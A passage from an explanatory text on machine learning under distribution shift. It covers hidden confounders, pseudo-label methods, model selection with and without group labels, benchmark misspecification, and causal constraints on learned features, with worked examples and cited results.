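The observed relation between $X$ and $Y$ changes whenever $U$ becomes more or less common, even if every mechanism is fixed so that $P(Y \mid X, u)$ never changes.

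Suppose that three hospitals treat a disease whose severity is 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and that nobody records the severity. Sicker patients receive more of a drug, so doses vary around the hospital's severity, with variance 1/3. A patient's recovery score is

$$\text{score} = 20 + \text{dose} - 3 \times \text{severity}$$

The drug helps, since each extra unit adds a point to a patient's score. But a regression on the pooled data predicts a score of 18 minus the dose, because high doses mostly go to the hospital with the sickest patients. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In an experiment of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO learned the wrong direction for the effect, much as ordinary regression did.

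Knowing the drug's true effect is not enough to predict well either. At a fourth hospital with severity 5, the average dose is 5 and the average score is 10. The pooled regression predicts 13, which is off by 3. A rule with the correct effect, and the intercept that best fits the first three hospitals, predicts 14 plus the dose, or 19, which is off by 9.

Each hospital's average dose equals its severity, so adding that average to the regression as a proxy solves the problem. The regression then predicts 20 plus the patient's dose minus three times the hospital's average, which gives the correct value of 10 at the fourth hospital. Reddy and colleagues similarly found that adding summary statistics of each environment recovered the true direction, and that a further feature related to the hidden variable improved the predictions more.

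The average dose does not cause any individual's recovery, but it carries information about something that does. The same may be true of features in the 16 tables. In the sepsis prediction task, where sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, removing the non-causal feature that records the hospital lowered accuracy in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this is because hospitals serve groups with different risks.

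A proxy is robust only if its relation to the hidden variable stays the same across hospitals. If a fifth hospital has patients of severity 2 but prescribes an average dose of 4, the regression predicts an average score of 12 when the true average is 18.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work, divide the information that a prediction $\hat{Y}$ carries about the label into parts. With $\phi$ for the features that the model computes and $E$ for the environment,

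$$\begin{aligned} I(Y;\hat{Y}) ={}& I(\phi;Y \mid E) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)\big]\\ &+ \tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y)\big] - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat{Y}) \end{aligned}$$

The first term measures how informative the features are within each environment. The term $I(Y;E \mid \phi)$ measures how much their relation to the label differs between environments. A method that only looks for stable features may reduce this difference but make the features less informative, whereas a good proxy reduces the difference and makes them more informative. The equation describes the environments it is computed on, so it does not guarantee anything about a new one.

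Using the three feature sets of Nastl and Hardt, they measured these accuracies on shifted data:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The arguably causal features and the full set both outperformed the causal features for every method, by seven points for XGBoost. The full set differed little from the arguably causal features, and was slightly worse for three of the five methods. XGBoost's accuracy fell by 11.3 points from familiar to shifted data with the causal features, but by only 8.2 points with all features.

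These figures fit the hidden-confounder explanation, but extra features might also help simply by adding information about the label. The results of invariant causal prediction are more specific evidence. If the tables had contained every direct cause and the mechanisms had been constant, the set of direct causes should have passed the test. No set of features passed in four of six tasks, so at least one of these assumptions probably failed, unless the test was at fault.

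### Using an unstable feature safely

A feature whose relation to the label changes is still useful to anyone who can find out what the new relation is. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose a way to do this with unlabelled data from the new environment. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, starts from a predictor that uses only stable features, which an invariant learning method might supply. It then takes three steps in the new environment:

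1. Label the new examples with the stable predictor. These "pseudo-labels" contain mistakes, but at a known rate.
2. Measure how the unstable feature relates to the pseudo-labels, and correct for the mistakes.
3. Combine the stable prediction with the corrected prediction from the unstable feature.

In Colored MNIST, the stable predictor follows shape and is right 75% of the time. If colour matches the true label with an unknown rate $m$ in the new environment, it matches the pseudo-label with a rate of

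$$0.75\,m + 0.25\,(1-m) = 0.25 + 0.5\,m$$

In the test environment the two agree on 30% of the images, so $m$ must be 10%. The best rule is then to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which is right 90% of the time. Colour, the unstable feature, is now more accurate than the predictor that supplied its training labels, although the method used no true labels from the new environment.

The calculation depends on an assumption that Eastwood and colleagues call complementarity. Given the label and the environment, the stable features $X_S$ and the unstable features $X_U$ must be independent:

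$$X_S \perp X_U \mid Y, E$$

The stable features must also carry some information about the label in the new environment. Colored MNIST satisfies complementarity because each digit's colour was assigned from its label alone, regardless of its shape.

Suppose instead that someone colours the new images according to the digit, so that colour matches shape in 30% of cases. The unlabelled images look the same as before, so the method again infers a match rate of 10% between colour and label. The true rate is 40% (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25). Predicting the opposite of colour is now right only 60% of the time, 15 points less than using shape alone. The user cannot distinguish the two cases from the unlabelled images, and has to know how the colours were assigned.

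Real data may not satisfy the assumption well enough for the method to help. Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive with the method on a medical dataset not constructed for this problem.

### Which relations will stay the same?

Causal relations that vary between settings would not surprise social scientists. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Selecting only causal features is therefore a poor rule, though knowing the causes can still help guide the choice.

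*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this weaker way. The system builds new features from the columns of a table. It first estimates a causal graph, then gives its search a bonus for features built from likely causes, without forbidding the others. Under both imposed and natural shifts, its performance dropped by up to four times less than that of a comparable system without causal guidance. The theoretical argument assumes that the mechanisms do not change, and the paper lists hidden confounders and biased selection among the things that would break it.

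A well-known medical example shows how causal knowledge can help. In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on hospital records to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, who could safely stay at home. As Nastl and Hardt recount, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk in these records because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Patients with asthma who stayed at home would not receive that treatment.

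A rule that kept only causal features could well have kept asthma, because asthma does affect survival, partly by changing the treatment. The problem is that its relation to survival depends on a hospital policy that would no longer apply to patients sent home. A robust predictor needs an assumption about which relations will hold under the changes it is likely to meet. That assumption can come from a causal account of how the data arose, records from several environments, or familiarity with how people collected the data.

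## How can one choose between methods without seeing the new data?

Almost every method for robustness has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of passes through the data. Researchers usually try many values and keep the model that does best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This step makes its own assumption, that a good validation score predicts a good score on the new data.

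### What group labels give away

Suppose a search over settings has produced two models for the two-story data, one that relies on shape and one that relies on colour. The validation data come from the same distribution as the training data. The table shows how the models score under four criteria.

| Criterion | Shape model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the worse of the two labels | 75% | 85% |
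| Worst-group accuracy, groups defined by label and colour | 75% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy, groups defined by label and shape | 0% | 85% |

The last two rows use the same models and images but lead to opposite choices. Whoever defines the groups decides which feature to treat as spurious, and the criterion then selects the model that ignores that feature. Grouping by colour is right in story A but wrong in story B.

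Just Train Twice does not need group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues found that its gains and those of Learning from Failure largely disappear without group labels for validation. Creager and colleagues also relied on group labels for validation in EIIL's larger experiments.

Even ordinary training (ERM) improves a great deal when its settings are chosen using group labels. The table compares worst-group accuracies with and without such tuning. The ERM results are from *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023). For Just Train Twice, the results with group labels are Liu and colleagues' own, and those without are from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

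| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7% | 72.6% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. But the labels made a difference of 14 to 33 points, compared with at most about 3 for the choice between the two methods.

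### Choosing without group labels

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping when average accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available. Stopping when accuracy on the worst label was highest reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

This result is encouraging for anyone without group labels, but it probably holds only when the worst group belongs to a label that the model handles badly overall, as blond men do in CelebA, where blond hair is the rarer label. The two-story data have no such imbalance, and the criterion selects colour in both stories.

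Tsirigotis and colleagues replace group labels with the predictions of a deliberately simple model. They train a linear classifier on features that a network learned without labels, and assume that this classifier relies on the spurious feature. They then sort the validation examples by true label $y$ and simple prediction $b$, and score a candidate model by

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\text{accuracy on examples with label } y \text{ and simple prediction } b$$

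where $K$ is the number of labels. With few labels, they use the lowest of these accuracies instead of the average. Their full method, which uses the simple classifier for training as well, reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. If the simple classifier follows colour in the two-story data, however, this criterion amounts to the third row of the table above and selects shape in both stories.

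Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training. A network classifies most images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, so a small change to the input flips its predictions on them far more often than on other images. Giving these examples more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. This approach again assumes that the exceptions break a spurious rule. In story B, they are examples whose labels differ from their cause by chance.

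Group labels do not guarantee a good choice either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that even accuracy averaged over labelled groups overestimated test performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. Some groups had very few validation examples, in one case only two. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a one-in-four chance of getting both examples right. If a search tries 20 such models with independent errors, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

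Group labels cannot help with a group that is missing from both the training and validation data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of coloured objects held by a robot arm. The task was to name the shape, and each shape appeared in only three of six colours in those data. On a test with all combinations, ERM scored 47.7%, Just Train Twice 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%. Their method scored 80.5%, which they attribute to the features learned without labels.

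### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared methods under the same careful tuning on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets. No method consistently beat ERM. As Lynch and colleagues summarise the result, ERM and the specialised methods performed about equally well on average.

Later comparisons show that how well a method works depends on the test data. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, with and without group labels. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. The best averages, about 66%, came from methods that retrain only the last layer on data with balanced labels. These gains were mostly on datasets with a strong spurious correlation or a rare label. Balancing the labels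 did not help when the test data contained groups absent from training.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the spurious correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance after the correlation reversed. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

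Lynch and colleagues designed Spawrious to make such reversals common. It contains computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In one version, 97% of bulldogs stand in a desert in one training environment and 87% in the other, but all stand on dirt in the test. A small pretrained network averaged 63.1% over six versions with ERM, 60.6% with IRM and 71.9% with the best method. That method makes the distribution of the network's features similar across environments.

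But matching feature distributions is risky as a general choice. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested related methods on three benchmarks with spurious correlations and very few unlabelled examples from the new distribution. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that they can match the spurious features, such as backgrounds, instead of the ones that matter.

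In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) tested 16 methods on nearly the same images of handwritten digits under different kinds of shift. When the test digits were rotated by a new angle, all the methods scored between 60.6% and 62.5%. When the link between colour and label changed, the scores ranged from 20.7% to 70.4%. The rotation results alone would suggest that the choice of method hardly matters.

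### When familiar and new accuracy rise together

ERM has a good record partly because models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. Miller and colleagues documented this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) for many models and for shifts in everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The two accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted on a suitably stretched scale. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this helps in choosing a model but not in predicting how accurate that model will be.

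The two-story data show when the pattern holds. Take models that follow shape and colour when they agree, and follow shape with probability $r$ when they disagree. In story A, if colour matches the label at a rate of $m$ in the new data, the accuracies are

$$\text{familiar: } 0.85 - 0.10\,r \qquad\qquad \text{new: } m + (0.75 - m)\,r$$

Relying more on shape always lowers accuracy on familiar data. It raises accuracy on new data only if $m$, the share of new cases in which colour matches the label, is below 0.75. If $m$ is 0.8, the colour model is the most accurate on both familiar and new data, even though colour is spurious. Models that rely on colour would therefore score higher on a benchmark with this shift.

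The same calculation shows that holding back one training environment and selecting the model that does best there does not work. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the colour model beats the shape model's 75% whichever environment one holds back.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks have this problem. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the two accuracies should not rise together under those conditions. One such condition, described in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the non-causal correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the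 new data. In most of the datasets Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined, the two accuracies still rise together. They recommend prioritising the few datasets where this does not happen, and looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If patients at a second hospital have tubes about as often, the model will do well there, and a benchmark using that hospital's data will not reveal the problem. The model will still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

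The benchmarks can still be useful despite this criticism. If the conditions where a model will be used change no more than those in the benchmark, the model with the best accuracy on familiar data may be the right choice. But a user has to know that the correlation will hold, and cannot learn this from the benchmark result.

Unlabelled data from the new distribution are not a reliable basis for choosing between methods. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested techniques that predict a model's accuracy from such data. These techniques failed on datasets whose groups came from a strong spurious correlation, but worked reasonably well on groups without one.

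### Failures hidden by an average

High average accuracy on new data can also hide a subset where the correlation reverses. Suppose 90% of new images come from a place where colour matches the label 95% of the time, and the rest come from a place where it matches 10% of the time. The colour model scores 86.5% overall and beats the shape model, but it is right on only 10% of the images from the second place.

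Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data.
2. Record which models classify each new example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher familiar accuracy tend to have lower new accuracy.

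They then checked each subset with models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up half of the new comments in CivilComments but only 6% of the images in PACS, which shows objects in different artistic styles.

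The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. The X-ray subset also differed from the rest in recognisable ways, such as a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

Even so, a reversed subset does not prove that the better models use a spurious feature. In the two-story data, a model's accuracy on images whose colour does not match the label is $0.75\,r$, so models with higher familiar accuracy do worse on these images in both stories. In story A these images expose a shortcut, but in story B the label on them differs from its cause only by chance.

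OODSelect also needs labelled new data, so it can be used to audit a benchmark but not to choose a model in advance. It does not identify the feature responsible either. When the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what set the subsets apart, the answers were inconsistent.

### Measuring how much each feature varies

Someone who has only the training environments can measure how much each feature's correlation with the label differs between them. Zhou and colleagues propose this as a quick estimate of how informative the environments are. For feature $j$ and environment $e$, let $\hat{\rho}_j^{(e)}$ be the correlation between the feature and the label. Their measure is

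$$\hat{\gamma} = \operatorname{median}_j\Big(\max_e \hat{\rho}_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat{\rho}_j^{(e)}\Big)$$

For images, the measure uses features from the last hidden layer of an ERM network. On Waterbirds, removing the shared correlation between bird and background raised the measure from 0.22 to 0.42. The same change had improved IRM's worst-group accuracy. The pattern was the same on CelebA and Colored MNIST. This is only a rough validation, since weakening a misleading correlation makes a task easier anyway.

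When the value is low, Zhou and colleagues advise that collecting more varied environments is usually better than collecting more examples from similar ones. The separate ranges are often more informative than the median, which could be zero if only one of a dataset's ten features was unstable. In story A, colour's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, a range of 0.2, while shape's is 0.5 in both, a range of zero.

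The measure can also make a causal feature look spurious. Suppose 95% of the digits in the second environment were above 4, with the labelling procedure unchanged. Shape's correlation with the label would fall from 0.50 to 0.24, a larger change than colour's, even though a given shape would still lead to the same label just as often. With only 100 examples per environment, differences of 0.1 are also common by chance.

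A high value does not guarantee safety either, because two features can each vary a lot while some combination of them stays constant. Also, a feature that was stable in every training environment can still change in the next one.

### Reversing the roles

Another check is to run a method on two datasets in which the causal and spurious features have swapped places, as Lin and colleagues did with Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL succeeds on the first but fails on the second, which shows that on such data it relies on shape whichever feature is causal, so its success on Colored MNIST is not evidence that it finds causal features.

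For the test to be fair, the pooled data should look the same in both versions. Otherwise, a method might pass just by relying on whichever feature is more accurate. The user must also choose settings by the same rule both times, without using group labels, because those labels would reveal the answer.

If a method fails on one version of the test, it relies on a hidden assumption, though that assumption may still be right for the user's own data. The user cannot tell from the test which version their data resemble. A method that passes both versions must be using extra information, such as environment labels, and may fail on a dataset where that information is missing or misleading.

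A user can also test what a finished model relies on. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. If a cue usually accompanies a certain label, the method looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different label. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often there than when the cue is absent:

$$P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \neq y_k) \;>\; P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid \text{cue absent})$$

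Here $y_k$ is the cue's usual label and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. If the data contain enough exceptions, the comparison can show that a model relies on a cue, but not whether that reliance is a mistake. A model that follows colour would look equally suspicious in both stories, even though colour is the cause in story B.

### Writing down the causal graph

Kaur and colleagues make the assumption explicit before training. The user lists recorded attributes that do not cause the label, such as lighting or background, and states how each one relates to it. The causal graph then implies a constraint on the features that the model may use:

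| Why the attribute and the label are related | Constraint on the model's features |
|---|---|
| They are not related | Independent of the attribute |
| The attribute is an effect of the label | Independent of the attribute among examples with the same label |
| A hidden common cause affects both | Independent of the attribute |
| The way people selected the examples links them | Independent of the attribute among examples with the same label |

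In Colored MNIST, colour is an effect of the label, so the second row applies. Shape satisfies that row's constraint because, once the label is known, shape provides no further information about colour. But shape and colour agree in 67.5% of the pooled images, so a method that required unconditional independence from colour would penalise the right feature. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for every type of relation, so a method with one fixed constraint must fail on some datasets.

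If the causal features are distributed differently in different environments, the constraint should apply within each environment. Kaur and colleagues tested this on photographs of toys in which the lighting was an effect of the label and each environment contained different toys. The correct constraint, which compares toys with the same label in the same environment, gave 85.4% accuracy. Ignoring the environment gave 79.7%, ignoring the label 76.2%, and ignoring both 72.7%. ERM scored 65.5%, so even the wrong constraints helped here, but accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers weighted a wrong constraint too heavily.

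The data can rule out some graphs. For example, if an attribute is correlated with the label, the first row cannot be right. But Kaur and colleagues find that when the causal features vary between environments, the other three rows cannot be distinguished from data alone, so a person has to decide. Checking the constraint doesn't identify which feature is the attribute either. Shape and colour are independent given the label in both stories, so a user who wrongly lists the cause as an attribute would see no violation.

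The constraints are necessary but not sufficient. A model that gives every image the same prediction satisfies all of them, and they don't cover spurious features that nobody recorded. The user also has to choose how strongly to enforce them. Kaur and colleagues made that choice using validation data from the test distribution, which someone preparing for unseen conditions would not have.
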